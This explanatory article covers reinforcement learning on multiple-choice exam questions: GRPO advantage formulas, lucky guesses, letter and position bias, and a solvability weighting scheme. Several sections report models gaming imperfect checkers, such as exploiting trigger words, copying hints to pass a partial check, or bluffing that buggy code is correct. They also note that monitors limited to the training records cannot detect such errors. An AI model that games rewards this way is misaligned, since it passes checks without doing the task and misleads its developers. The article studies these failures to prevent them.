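# Guessing, option elimination and choices-only shortcuts in reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions

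## How an exam question becomes a training reward

A large language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers, determine how probable each next token is. Developers first fit these parameters to a huge collection of existing text. Many then use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, some procedure scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. When the score comes from an automatic check against a known correct answer, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Most of the early training problems came from mathematics and programming, because a computer can compare a final number or run a set of tests without a human marker.

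Multiple-choice exam questions extend the same method to medicine, law and the sciences. The model reads a question with its lettered options, writes out some reasoning and ends with a letter, which a short program checks against the answer key. This training signal is objective and easy to compute, but it is weak because a model can reach the right letter without knowing the subject. Researchers have disagreed since the first experiments in early 2025 about how often that happens in training and how much it harms the result.

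### One question, eight answers

Many of the medical experiments train on MedQA, a dataset of questions from real and mock medical board exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020, *What Disease does this Patient Have?*). The English part has 12,723 questions, 10,178 of them for training. *MED-RLVR* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an early trial of RLVR on medical exams, reproduces a typical question.

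A 23-year-old woman, 22 weeks pregnant, has had burning when urinating since the day before. Extra water and cranberry extract have not helped. She has no fever, normal blood pressure and pulse, and no tenderness over the kidneys. The candidate must choose the best treatment from (A) ampicillin, (B) ceftriaxone, (C) ciprofloxacin, (D) doxycycline, (E) nitrofurantoin and (F) none of the above. The keyed answer is E. The findings point to a bladder infection that has not reached the kidneys. Nitrofurantoin suits that, and doctors accept it in the middle of pregnancy, but they avoid doxycycline and ciprofloxacin because they may harm the fetus.

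During training, the model answers this question several times. Each answer is drawn at random from the model's probabilities, so the answers can differ. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026) drew eight answers per question in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, and Schumann and Riezler (2025) drew 32 in the mathematics experiments of *Boosting Process-Correct CoT Reasoning by Modeling Solvability of Multiple-Choice QA*. Each answer consists of a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, which is the text the model writes before its final answer, and then the letter.

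The letter-match reward is 1 if the chosen letter is correct and 0 otherwise. The code first has to find the letter, so formatting matters a little. Zhang and colleagues deduct a point when the output lacks the required layout, and Schumann and Riezler treat an answer with no recoverable letter as wrong. Nothing else in the reasoning trace affects the score.

Suppose the eight samples for the pregnant patient end in A, E, C, A, E, B, A and D. (The question is real, but these answers are invented for the arithmetic.) The two E samples score 1 and the other six score 0. One E sample might identify a bladder infection and pick the drug for the right reasons, while the other diagnoses a kidney infection, against the evidence, and names nitrofurantoin anyway. The second sample's score is a spurious reward, meaning a reward for a correct letter that follows flawed reasoning. Conversely, one of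 the A samples may have recognised the bladder infection, ruled out both drugs that are unsafe in pregnancy, and made a mistake only in the final choice. It scores 0, the same as the sample that prescribed doxycycline.

### From rewards to advantages

If a model already answers a question correctly every time, one more correct answer teaches it nothing, so training compares each reward with the reward the model was expected to get. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older algorithm that Zhang and colleagues used, trains a second network to predict the expected reward, and that network is typically about as large as the model itself. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), instead uses the average reward of a group of samples for the same question.

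The resulting number is the advantage, which says how much better a sample did than its group and sets how strongly training reinforces it. Two versions are in use:

Dr. GRPO: Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

GRPO: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

Here rᵢ is the reward of sample i, r̄ is the mean reward of the group, and σ is the group's standard deviation, which measures how far the rewards spread around their mean. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, later proposed Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), a correction to GRPO that leaves out the division by σ. With letter-match rewards, if k of the G samples are correct, then r̄ = k/G and σ = √(k(G − k))/G.

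For the pregnant patient question, k = 2 and G = 8, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Under Dr. GRPO, each E sample has an advantage of +0.75 and each other sample has −0.25. Under GRPO, the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58. The optimiser then raises the probability of samples with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest, while limiting the size of each step.

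The reward depends only on the final letter, but every token in a sample carries the same advantage. The step therefore makes the whole text of both E samples more probable, including the wrong kidney diagnosis, and makes the sensible parts of the A sample less probable. The method works to the extent that sound reasoning ends in the right letter more often than unsound reasoning does, so that the misplaced credit averages out over thousands of questions.

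The table shows both advantages for a group of eight samples.

| Correct samples | Dr. GRPO: correct sample | Dr. GRPO: wrong sample | GRPO: correct sample | GRPO: wrong sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | +0.875 | −0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 of 8 | +0.75 | −0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 of 8 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.125 | −0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
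| 8 of 8 | 0 | – | 0 | – |

A group of samples has no effect on training when its answers are all right or all wrong, because there is no difference between them to learn from. The standard deviation of the rewards is then zero, and GRPO's advantage counts as zero. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, estimate from the recorded success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems that 44% of groups of eight would be all right or all wrong.

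In both GRPO and Dr. GRPO, a correct sample has its largest advantage when it is the only correct one in its group, as Schumann and Riezler point out. GRPO strengthens this effect by dividing by σ. With one correct answer in eight, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1.0 for a correct answer in an evenly split group. Under Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, the advantages are 0.875 and 0.5.

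The total update for a question behaves differently from the advantages of single samples. Bay and Yearick prove that it is proportional to σ under GRPO and to σ² under Dr. GRPO, so evenly split groups move the parameters most under either method. A group with one correct answer in eight moves them 66% as far as an evenly split group under GRPO and 44% as far under Dr. GRPO, if the correct and wrong samples differ by the same amount in both groups. Liu and colleagues call GRPO's extra weight on very hard and very easy questions a difficulty bias, and they drop the division by σ to remove it.

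Liu and colleagues also removed the original GRPO objective's division by answer length. Because of that division, a short correct answer gets a stronger push per token than a long correct one, and a long wrong answer gets a weaker penalty per token than a short wrong one. In their mathematics experiments, removing it shortened wrong answers without loss of accuracy. On exam questions, the division would probably favour a bare guess over a worked answer that ends in the same letter, though they did not test this.

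Guo and colleagues describe their training as GRPO, but their settings list a "leave-one-out" advantage, which subtracts the average of the other seven rewards from each sample's reward. Bay and Yearick show that this equals the Dr. GRPO advantage times a constant (8/7 for groups of eight), which a change in learning rate can offset. Schumann and Riezler also use Dr. GRPO as their baseline. The findings of Guo's team and of Schumann and Riezler therefore apply to training without the division by σ. Standard GRPO would weight hard questions more heavily than their runs did.

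### Why developers want exam questions

Multiple-choice questions are plentiful, and professionals wrote many of them for human candidates. They also write the wrong options, which the testing literature calls distractors, and good distractors attract people who only partly know the topic. Multiple-choice answers are also far easier to mark than free text. Guo and colleagues list pairs such as vitamin B1 and thiamine, two names for the same substance. A program that compared written answers word by word would mark a correct answer wrong if it used the other name, a problem that doesn't arise when the answer is a letter.

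Besides MedQA, five question collections recur in the experiments. *MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) contains 193,155 four-option questions from Indian postgraduate medical entrance exams and mock tests. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) has 12,032 questions in 14 fields, including law and health, with up to ten options each, partly to make lucky guesses rarer. *SuperGPQA* (2025) covers 285 graduate disciplines, and Guo and colleagues use its clinical questions as a test. *MedXpertQA* (Zuo, Qu and colleagues, 2025) has 4,460 questions at the level of medical specialists, some with images. The AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), from *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018), has 7,787 grade-school science questions and is the easiest of the group for people.

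Wang and colleagues took most of MMLU-Pro's questions from MMLU, an older four-option benchmark, and had a language model, GPT-4-Turbo, write the additional distractors. Their expert reviewers then found 350 wrong keys among the MMLU questions and 1,953 cases where a distractor was actually correct. They corrected or removed what they found. In a training set without this kind of review, every such mistake would carry over into the reward.

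### Closed and open answer spaces

Mathematics problems in RLVR usually have an open answer space. The answer could be any number or expression, so a blind guess has almost no chance of being right. Guo and colleagues call the range of possible outputs "effectively unbounded". A multiple-choice question has a closed answer space of four, six or ten letters, which gives it a substantial chance level. The chance level is the accuracy of uniform guessing, or 1 divided by the number of options. It depends more on the question's format than on its subject. Schumann and Riezler point out that NuminaMath, a widely used mathematics training set, contains a large fraction of multiple-choice items.

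The number of options can vary within one dataset. When Jin and colleagues released MedQA, they deleted one wrong option at random from each American question and shuffled the rest, leaving four options and a 25% chance of guessing correctly. Zhang and colleagues trained on the original version, where the question about the pregnant patient has six options and the chance of guessing correctly is about 17%.

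If a model cannot solve an open-ended problem and a guess succeeds once in a thousand tries, a group of eight answers will contain a correct one less than 1% of the time. In the other groups every answer is wrong, so all the advantages are zero and the parameters don't change. If the model instead picks letters blindly on a six-option question, 77% of groups of eight will contain at least one correct answer. With ten options, 57% will. The multiple-choice format therefore lets many more questions the model cannot solve change its parameters, and these changes reinforce whatever text happened to precede the right letter.

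There are four ways a model can pick the correct letter without solving the problem. It can guess at random and get lucky. It can favour certain positions or letters regardless of the options' content, and earn a reward whenever the answer key happens to match. It can rule out implausible options and choose among the rest. Or it can ignore the question and rely on cues in the options, such as one answer being longer or more carefully worded than the others.

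## Lucky guesses and what they teach

Guo and colleagues separate spurious rewards from deserved ones by splitting the probability of a reward according to the quality of the reasoning trace (the vertical bar means "given"):

P(reward) = P(sound trace) × P(correct letter | sound trace) + P(flawed trace) × P(correct letter | flawed trace)

The product that involves the flawed trace is the probability of a spurious reward. Guo's team model the chance that a flawed trace ends in the correct letter as

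P(correct letter | flawed trace) = (1 − λ)s + λ/n

A question has n options. A fraction λ of flawed traces end in a blind guess, which is right with probability 1/n. The rest reach the correct option with probability s, because something other than sound reasoning, such as weak distractors, leads the model to favour it.

Suppose that half of the flawed traces on the six-option question about the pregnant patient with a bladder infection end in a blind pick. In the other half, the model mistakenly diagnoses a kidney infection but rules out the drugs that may harm the fetus, and so chooses nitrofurantoin, the correct answer, 60% of the time. A flawed trace then earns a reward with probability 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5/6, or about 0.38. With twenty options instead of six, the probability would fall only to about 0.33, because the added options would make blind picks less likely to succeed but would not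 affect the other half of the traces unless they drew the model away from nitrofurantoin.

Guo's team did not estimate λ or s, but they did measure how often spurious rewards occur. DeepSeek-V3.1 judged the answers and reasoning in responses from two smaller models, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and people then checked its judgements. On MMLU-Pro questions, the spurious rate was 0.241 with two options and 0.095 with ten. The figures come from 400 annotated pairs of responses, so sampling error is only about two percentage points.

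These rates appear to be shares of all judged responses, not the conditional probability in the formula. If about half of the traces were flawed in each format, blind guessing alone would produce spurious rates of 0.25 with two options and 0.05 with ten. The measured two-option rate fits this estimate, but the ten-option rate is nearly twice as high as estimated, which suggests that blind guessing doesn't fully explain the correct answers from flawed traces.

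The rates are higher as a share of rewards. Models that Guo's team trained and tested in the same format answered about 79% of two-option questions and 54% of ten-option questions correctly. If the judged responses were about as accurate, roughly three in ten rewards were spurious with two options and one in six with ten options.

### Eight blind guesses

Suppose a model cannot work out the answer to a four-option question and picks a letter uniformly at random in each of eight samples. The probability that all eight are wrong is 0.75⁸, or about 0.10, so at least one sample earns a reward about 90% of the time. Exactly one of the eight is correct about 27% of the time.

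A lone correct guess in a group of eight gets the largest advantage possible for that group size (0.875 under Dr. GRPO, about 2.65 under GRPO), although its reasoning may be no better than that of the other seven samples. Whether this does lasting harm depends on what the lucky traces have in common.

### When luck cancels out

Ignoring refinements such as the limit on step size, training moves the parameters in the direction

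Σ Aᵢ ∇log P(traceᵢ) + Σ Aᵢ ∇log P(letterᵢ | traceᵢ)

The sums run over the samples in a group, and Aᵢ is the advantage of sample i. The gradient ∇log P(x) is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the log-probability of x fastest.

Consider the sum over traces. The advantages depend only on the letters, because the reward does. If the model draws each letter independently of the trace before it, the average of the product Aᵢ ∇log P(traceᵢ) equals the product of the two averages, and both of those are zero. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so their average is zero. The average of ∇log P(trace) over the model's own samples is also zero, because

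Σ P(trace) ∇log P(trace) = Σ ∇P(trace) = ∇(1) = 0

where the sums run over all possible traces, whose probabilities always total 1. So the expected update to the trace is zero. The result holds for GRPO as well as Dr. GRPO, since the standard deviation in GRPO also depends only on the letters.

The sum over letters is nonzero, and it makes the keyed letter more probable for this question, which amounts to memorising the answer key. Over many questions, it also favours any letter that the key uses more often than the others.

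Even for the traces, the effects of lucky guesses cancel only on average. Each step still reinforces some arbitrary text, which slows learning from the questions where the reward does carry information. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad et al., 2026) calculates by how much for any checker that makes random mistakes. The speed and direction of learning depend on J, the rate at which the checker accepts good answers minus the rate at which it accepts bad ones. Bad answers die out when J is positive and take over when it is negative, while training has no direction when J is zero. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of such errors, explains why the rate of false acceptance does little harm by itself. Subtracting the group's average reward removes it, leaving a signal J times as strong as it would be with a perfect checker.

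The formula gives a mild penalty when it is applied to exam questions with sound traces as the good answers. If a sound trace always ends in the right letter and a flawed one ends in a random guess among n options, J is 1 − 1/n, or 0.5 with two options, 0.75 with four and 0.9 with ten. The model learns more slowly but still in the right direction, provided that some of its traces are sound. If none are, there is no good reasoning for the reward to reinforce.

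Experiments with deliberately corrupted rewards mostly agree. In results that Gupta and Joshi collected, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% under correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed. In a different experiment, flipping the rewards of 10% of individual samples lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, more than flipping the rewards of whole groups did. Lucky guesses also corrupt rewards one sample at a time, so this experiment is the closer match. Rad's team also found that wrongly accepted answers did more harm than wrongly rejected ones at the same J, and a lucky guess is a wrongly accepted answer.

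Rulin Shao and colleagues first reported that some models improve even when the rewards are random. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of the open model OLMo-2 7B on the same stored answers to arithmetic problems, with the same coin-flip rewards, in 16 runs each. The version from the end of general pretraining gained 0.6 percentage points in accuracy on average. A slightly later version, from when its developers had begun to add more task-focused text, gained 4.5 points on average and rose from 13.5% to 80.0% in its best run. The derivation above doesn't rule this out, because it concerns the average of a single step. Accuracy depends on many steps together, and some runs drift towards skills that the model already had but seldom used.

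The cause is still in dispute. Shao's team suspected that clipping, which limits how far one update can move a probability, favours what the model already tends to write, but other researchers have argued against this. Another group blamed test questions that had leaked into the pretraining data, but leakage cannot explain gains on the newly generated problems that Mao and colleagues used. Either way, a rise in accuracy after training on exam questions doesn't prove that the answer key caused it. A control run with random rewards would help to show whether it did.

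### When luck pushes in one direction

Luck stops cancelling out when the correct letter goes along with some feature of the output. Suppose a fraction h of a model's traces are short, short traces end in the right letter with probability a, and long ones do so with probability b. For a question with G samples, the average Dr. GRPO push towards short traces (the change in their log-odds for a step of unit size) is

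(1 − 1/G) × h(1 − h) × (a − b)

If a equals b, the push is zero, as derived above. Now suppose that half the traces are short, and that short traces succeed 30% of the time and long ones 25%. With eight samples, the push is about 0.011 per question. Random variation in a single question is nearly seven times as large, which hides the effect. Averaging over more questions reduces the variation without shrinking the push. After 200 questions, the average push is about twice the remaining variation, and after the 10,178 training questions in MedQA, it is about 15 times as large.

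Short traces can gain such an edge even when they reflect no knowledge. A long but mistaken derivation may lead the model to a tempting distractor and make it do worse than chance, whereas guessing would match chance. Guessing then earns more reward, so the model would learn to reason less on the questions where it reasons badly. Similarly, if the key is C slightly more often than chance, a habit of answering C has a small edge on every question.

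Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this kind of regularity on arithmetic tasks by planting errors in the checker. According to the figures in Gupta and Joshi, a checker that accepted any output containing the word "python" reduced the true success rate from 85.6% to 0.6%. A checker that accepted any output opening with "Certainly" left the model stuck at 64.3%. When the planted error occurred only half the time, the model did not exploit it. The damage tracked the advantage of using the trigger multiplied by how often the model already used it, much as in the formula above. Egashira and colleagues conclude that the overall error rate, and J with it, poorly predicts the effect of training.

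Always choosing the same letter on four-option questions is right only slightly more than a quarter of the time, so this habit should lose to honest reasoning on questions the model usually solves and do well on those it can hardly solve. Which strategy earns more can also change during training. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes a task in which a model must say whether a program has a bug. The model can try to find an input that makes the program fail, or it can declare the program correct, a bluff that always earns the reward when the tests have missed the bug. In one version, a checker must confirm each failing input before the attempt earns a reward. In the other, attempts are rewarded at random, at the starting model's success rate. The two versions offer the same expected reward at the start but can lead to opposite results, probably because better attempts earn more only when they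 are checked. On exam questions, reasoning can also earn more as it improves, while a blind guess among n options is still right 1/n of the time, so the danger that the model learns to guess is greatest early in training and on hard questions.

### Discounting questions the model cannot solve

Schumann and Riezler try to remove the benefit of luck by giving less weight to questions on which the model's success looks like chance. They treat each answer as a coin toss with an unknown true success rate μ, and before seeing any answers they regard every value of μ from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After k correct answers out of G, Bayes' rule gives

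μ ~ Beta(1 + k, 1 + G − k)

The Beta distribution is a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability, and here it concentrates around k/G as the number of samples grows. The solvability of the question is the probability, under this distribution, that the true success rate exceeds chance level:

solvability = P(μ > 1/n)

The calculation has a convenient equivalent. Solvability is the probability that G + 1 blind guesses would produce k correct answers or fewer, so a high value means that guessing would rarely do better. The method then multiplies each Dr. GRPO advantage in the group by the solvability:

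Aᵢ = solvability × (rᵢ − r̄)

The table applies this to eight samples on a four-option question.

| Correct samples | Probability under blind guessing | Solvability | Dr. GRPO advantage of a correct sample | Advantage after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.08 | – | – |
| 1 | 27% | 0.30 | 0.875 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 31% | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 21% | 0.83 | 0.625 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 9% | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
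| 5 | 2% | 0.99 | 0.375 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.4% | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.04% | 1.00 | 0.125 | 0.12 |

After weighting, a lone correct answer has an advantage of only 0.26, compared with 0.48 for a correct answer in a half-solved group. The discount becomes severe with more samples. In the mathematics runs, which used five-option questions and 32 samples, a single correct answer gives a solvability of about 0.006, so the update for that question almost disappears.

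The weighting has two weaknesses. First, it only partly removes the effect of luck, because a model that guesses blindly will often score above chance in a small group of samples. The solvability of a purely guessed four-option question averages 0.56 with eight samples and 0.53 with 32, so such questions keep about half their weight. Second, it does not correct for s, the leaning towards the right option in the formula of Guo's team. If a model reaches the right letter 80% of the time because the distractors are absurd, the question's solvability is close to 1 and every flawed trace keeps nearly all its advantage.

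Schumann and Riezler first checked the idea without reinforcement learning. They drew 32 answers per question, grouped the questions by how many answers were correct, and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 2,000 questions from one group at a time, each paired with one correct answer. They did this for AQuA (algebra word problems), SocialIQA (questions about social situations) and MedMCQA, the Indian medical entrance questions. In all three, accuracy improved most after training on questions the model sometimes got right. Questions it nearly always or almost never got right helped less. The weaker result for the questions it almost never got right fits the idea that their correct answers were mostly luck. They used medical questions only in this experiment.

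They also trained a separate scoring model to pick the best trace among several that ended in the correct answer. Labelling the training traces by solvability, instead of simply as correct, raised the share of chosen traces with correct reasoning by 0.5 to 2.7 percentage points across six comparisons.

The reinforcement learning runs on mathematics trained Llama 3 1B, a small model, on AQuA and tested it on AQuA and on multiple-choice versions of MATH and GSM8K, two other collections of mathematics problems. The runs on images trained Aya 8B to name either the region where a photograph was taken, from four options, or the year, from three, with eight samples per question. GPT-4.1 judged the traces, so the process accuracy in the table (the share of correct answers whose trace is also correct) is only as reliable as its judgments. "Weighted" means Dr. GRPO with the solvability weight. All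 figures are percentages, and those for trained models are averages over three training runs.

| Trained on | Tested on | Process: base | Process: Dr. GRPO | Process: weighted | Answers: base | Answers: Dr. GRPO | Answers: weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | AQuA | 47.0 | 63.7 | 65.0 | 41.9 | 58.9 | 59.5 |
| AQuA | MATH | 45.7 | 46.3 | 50.0 | 45.1 | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| AQuA | GSM8K | 66.0 | 71.2 | 73.5 | 55.6 | 77.4 | 78.2 |
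| Region | Region | 47.0 | 50.2 | 55.2 | 46.4 | 55.6 | 56.0 |
| Region | Year | 48.5 | 56.8 | 58.3 | 41.9 | 42.6 | 42.6 |
| Year | Region | 47.0 | 57.7 | 59.0 | 46.4 | 46.0 | 46.9 |
| Year | Year | 48.5 | 52.7 | 57.5 | 41.9 | 52.8 | 53.4 |

The weighting helped slightly, raising process accuracy by 1.3 to 5.0 points over plain Dr. GRPO and answer accuracy by 0 to 0.9 points. Permutation tests, which estimate how often a random relabelling of the runs would produce a gap as large, gave p-values for process accuracy of 0.008 on mathematics and 0.025 on images, and smaller p-values for answer accuracy. The gains are therefore probably real, though process accuracy was measured on 200 questions per test set. However, during the mathematics training, the weighted model was less likely than plain Dr. GRPO to get a question right at least once in four tries, because its answers had become less varied.

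Plain Dr. GRPO also improved process accuracy in every row, contrary to the expectation that spurious rewards wreck a model's reasoning. The MATH row is the least reassuring, because training raised answer accuracy from 45.1% to 62.5% but left process accuracy almost unchanged. By a rough estimate from the two columns, the share of all the model's answers that were right for the wrong reasons rose from about 24% to 34%, while the share with sound solutions also rose.

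### False rewards in programming

If spurious rewards did serious harm, a model trained with a careless checker should do worse than one trained with a strict checker. Chuyifei Zhang (2026) tested this for code in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, registering the design and the pass mark in advance. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B with GRPO on 250 short Python tasks for 400 steps, in groups of eight samples. One arm rewarded programs that passed the original tests, about three per task, and the other rewarded programs that passed a separate set of about 105 tests per task. Each arm had five runs.

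The careless tests did reward wrong programs. Training reward was 8.37 percentage points higher in the arm that used them, and about 15% of the rewarded programs failed the larger test set. A full audit found that 48% of those failures were wrong code, while most of the rest came from faults in the extra tests and similar problems. So roughly 7% of the rewards went to wrong programs.

Yet on 292 tasks that neither arm had trained on, the strict arm finished only 0.20 points ahead. The upper confidence bound on the gap was 0.75 points, within the 1.5-point margin the study had set beforehand. The share of rewards that went to failing programs did not grow during training. It also did not grow in two other small models, even when Zhang ran them for 800 steps.

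This channel could have done damage. In 12% to 14% of the groups with any rewarded program, depending on the model, every rewarded program failed the larger test set. All of the positive advantage in those groups therefore went to apparently wrong programs, as it goes to a lucky guess when that guess is the only correct answer. But the untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, and training did not make them settle on any particular one. On the task that produced the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so there was no shared trick for training to reinforce.

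Multiple-choice questions should be safer than programming tasks in one respect, because a wrong program that passes a weak test will pass it every time, while a guessed letter is right only by chance on each attempt. If persistent errors did little harm, blind guesses rewarded at a similar rate should do no more. This is good evidence against the idea that lucky guesses alone ruin a training run.

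But exam questions differ from the coding tasks in ways that matter more. The share of spurious rewards is probably higher, at about 17% to 30% by the rough estimate above, compared with about 7% in the code study. A habit of favouring one letter or skipping the derivation can earn rewards across the whole dataset, while each wrong program worked on only one task. The code study also scored its held-out tasks with the stricter tests, whereas a medical model usually faces new questions in the same lettered format, where guessing still earns marks. A comparable experiment on exam questions would need held-out questions without options, or a judge to assess the reasoning traces.

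Another limitation is that the models were small, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and gained only about two to three points on the held-out Python tasks from either kind of training. A loss at the upper bound of 0.75 points would be small in absolute terms, but it would amount to a quarter to a third of that gain.

### When accepted errors take over

Other small experiments have ended much worse. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse what decides the outcome. They divide answers into correct ones, accepted errors and rejected ones, and ask when accepted errors become a growing share, q, of everything the checker accepts. Let v be the average direction in parameter space that makes one type of answer more probable, with subscripts C, E and R for correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers. The share grows when

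(v_E − v_C) · (v_C − v_R) + q‖v_E − v_C‖² > 0

The term with q is never negative. It arises because accepted errors contribute to the update in proportion to their share, so they reinforce themselves. The other term is positive when the changes that separate correct answers from rejected ones also promote accepted errors over correct answers, and negative when those changes work against accepted errors.

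Pure luck does not meet this condition. Here the accepted errors are flawed traces with the right letter, and the rejected answers are flawed traces with a wrong letter. If the model picks the letter blindly, the traces in the two groups look alike on average, so v_E equals v_R for the traces and the left side becomes −(1 − q)‖v_C − v_R‖². This is negative whenever some rewarded traces are sound and differ from the flawed ones, so the share of spurious rewards shrinks as training goes on. The share can grow only if the rewarded flawed traces differ systematically from the unrewarded ones, as they do when the model uses a shortcut.

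Moya and colleagues built a case of this kind with Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace a string of digits according to given rules. The reward check covered only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning and a right ending, so the model could pass the check by copying it. They first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% copied hints and 40% rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, 99.4% of its answers on test prompts passed the check, but only 2.2% were correct.

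The set-up was designed to fail, with a shortcut that was easy, reliable and already common at the start, so the number doesn't predict the results of exam training. In a simpler simulation by the same team, correctness rose along with the reward when errors made up 10% of accepted answers at the start. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. These thresholds are specific to the simulation, but they suggest that the share of accepted answers that are wrong is worth measuring at the start of training.

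The training records cannot provide that measurement. The same team prove that prompts, answers and rewards look identical whether the accepted answers are right or wrong, so no monitor that sees only those records can tell the two cases apart. The solvability weight, which uses only the count of correct letters, gets round this limit by assuming that success near chance level is probably luck. That assumption is reasonable for guessing but doesn't help against a shortcut that succeeds well above chance.

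Outside information about some of the answers did help. Moya's team checked whether a random quarter of the accepted answers were truly correct and used the results to correct the updates. The model reached 95.2% correct on the digit task, against 97.2% when they checked every accepted answer. On exam questions, the equivalent would be a person or a trusted model reading a sample of the rewarded traces, which takes far more work than comparing two letters.

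## Favoured positions and the number of options

Lucky guesses mostly cancel out in training unless the correct letter correlates with some regular feature of the output. The simplest such feature is the letter itself. A model may favour the letter C, or it may favour the third option whatever its letter. The answer key may also contain too many Cs. Any of these can make a model answer C too often, so a count of its answers doesn't show which one is the cause.

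*Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls a preference for an option's letter "label bias" and a preference for its place in the list "position bias". Most studies use "position bias" for both, because the usual tests cannot separate them.

### Letters, places and answer keys

In the question about the pregnant patient, nitrofurantoin is option E. A model that answers E may have chosen the drug, the letter E or the fifth position, and a single ordering of the options cannot show which. The usual test is to shuffle the option texts while keeping the letters in alphabetical order. If nitrofurantoin moves to B and the model now answers B, it is following the content. If it still answers E, which is now a different drug, it is following the letter or the position.

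Shuffling the answer texts cannot separate a preference for a letter from a preference for a position, because E is fifth in every version. Separating them requires putting the letters out of order or removing them. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) removed the letters in a test of models that write exam questions. Without letters, the models put the correct answer first more often, so they have a preference for position itself.

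Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, replaced the option letters with identical dashes for models that answer questions. The models wrote out their chosen answers, and a program matched each one to the most similar option. Across several benchmarks, the variance in accuracy between option orderings fell to about a third of its original value. Because both the labels and the form of the answer changed, this drop can't be attributed to the labels alone.

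A skewed answer key can make a model look biased. In *PageRecall*, Chauhan (2026) built a system that answers questions about research papers. On 50 four-option test questions, it chose A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times, which Chauhan read as a bias towards the last option. The system then answered each question with the options in three orders and took a majority vote. Four answers changed and accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, so some bias was probably present. But the system still chose D 20 times, and only four of its answers were wrong. D was therefore correct for at least 16 of the 50 questions (32%), so much of the apparent preference came from the key.

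Answer keys can be far more skewed than this. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, always stores the correct answer as the first option. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) kept that order when showing the questions to people, who chose the first option 38.2% of the time, compared with 20.9% on other datasets with shuffled options. The paper treats the difference as a sign of position bias. However, the first option was always correct, so 38.2% is also the participants' accuracy and may reflect only what they knew. A training run on the unshuffled file would give full reward to a model that always answered A.

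Language models also spread correct answers unevenly across the options when they write questions. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* found that Llama models tended to put the correct answer under A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models under B, and Gemini models under B or C. Nearly all of them used D too rarely. A model trained on such questions will learn the pattern unless developers shuffle the options.

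### How training could strengthen a habit

Suppose C is the correct letter for 30% of four-option questions, and the other three letters share the remaining 70% equally. A model that cannot solve a question and picks letters uniformly earns 0.25 on average, while one that always says C earns 0.30. If the model says C in a fraction c of its guesses and spreads the rest evenly, its average reward is

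0.30c + (0.70/3)(1 − c) ≈ 0.233 + 0.067c

Every extra C raises the reward, so training reinforces guessing C at every value of c. For groups of eight, the Dr. GRPO formula for short traces in the last section gives a push on the log-odds of C of 0.875 × c(1 − c) × 0.067 per question. The push starts at about 0.011 when c is 0.25, grows to 0.015 when half of the guesses are C, and then shrinks towards zero as C takes over.

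Shuffling the options for every question makes each letter correct a quarter of the time, so the average reward for a guess is 0.25 whatever the value of c. This removes the reward for favouring a letter, but training on questions the model can only guess does nothing to reduce a habit it already has. The habit does lower the reward on questions the model can partly solve. If its reasoning finds the right answer 60% of the time but it guesses C in a third of its samples, its average reward is about 0.48 instead of 0.60, so training will reduce the habit.

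Models can pick up a pattern in an answer key from a few examples. Nowak and colleagues made 1,000 questions out of random words, each with four random options and an arbitrary "correct" answer, and put five solved examples in the prompt. When they moved the correct answer to a given position in the test question, they moved it to the same position in the examples. Random guessing would score about 25%, but thirteen open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters all averaged at least 40%, and some scored above 95%. Some models, such as GPT-OSS, explicitly mentioned the example answers in their reasoning. When the options were marked with dashes and the answers were written out, several models fell close to 25%, while others stayed near 50%. The models picked up the pattern from the prompt, without training, but training can reinforce the use of such a pattern if the reward follows it.

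Zheng and colleagues argue that GRPO is poorly suited to correcting a model's preference for one option position because it treats each ordering of a question as a separate question. If a model answers C in all eight samples for every ordering, the samples are all right when the correct option is under C and all wrong otherwise. Since the eight samples for each ordering get the same reward, they have no effect on training, and the preference survives.

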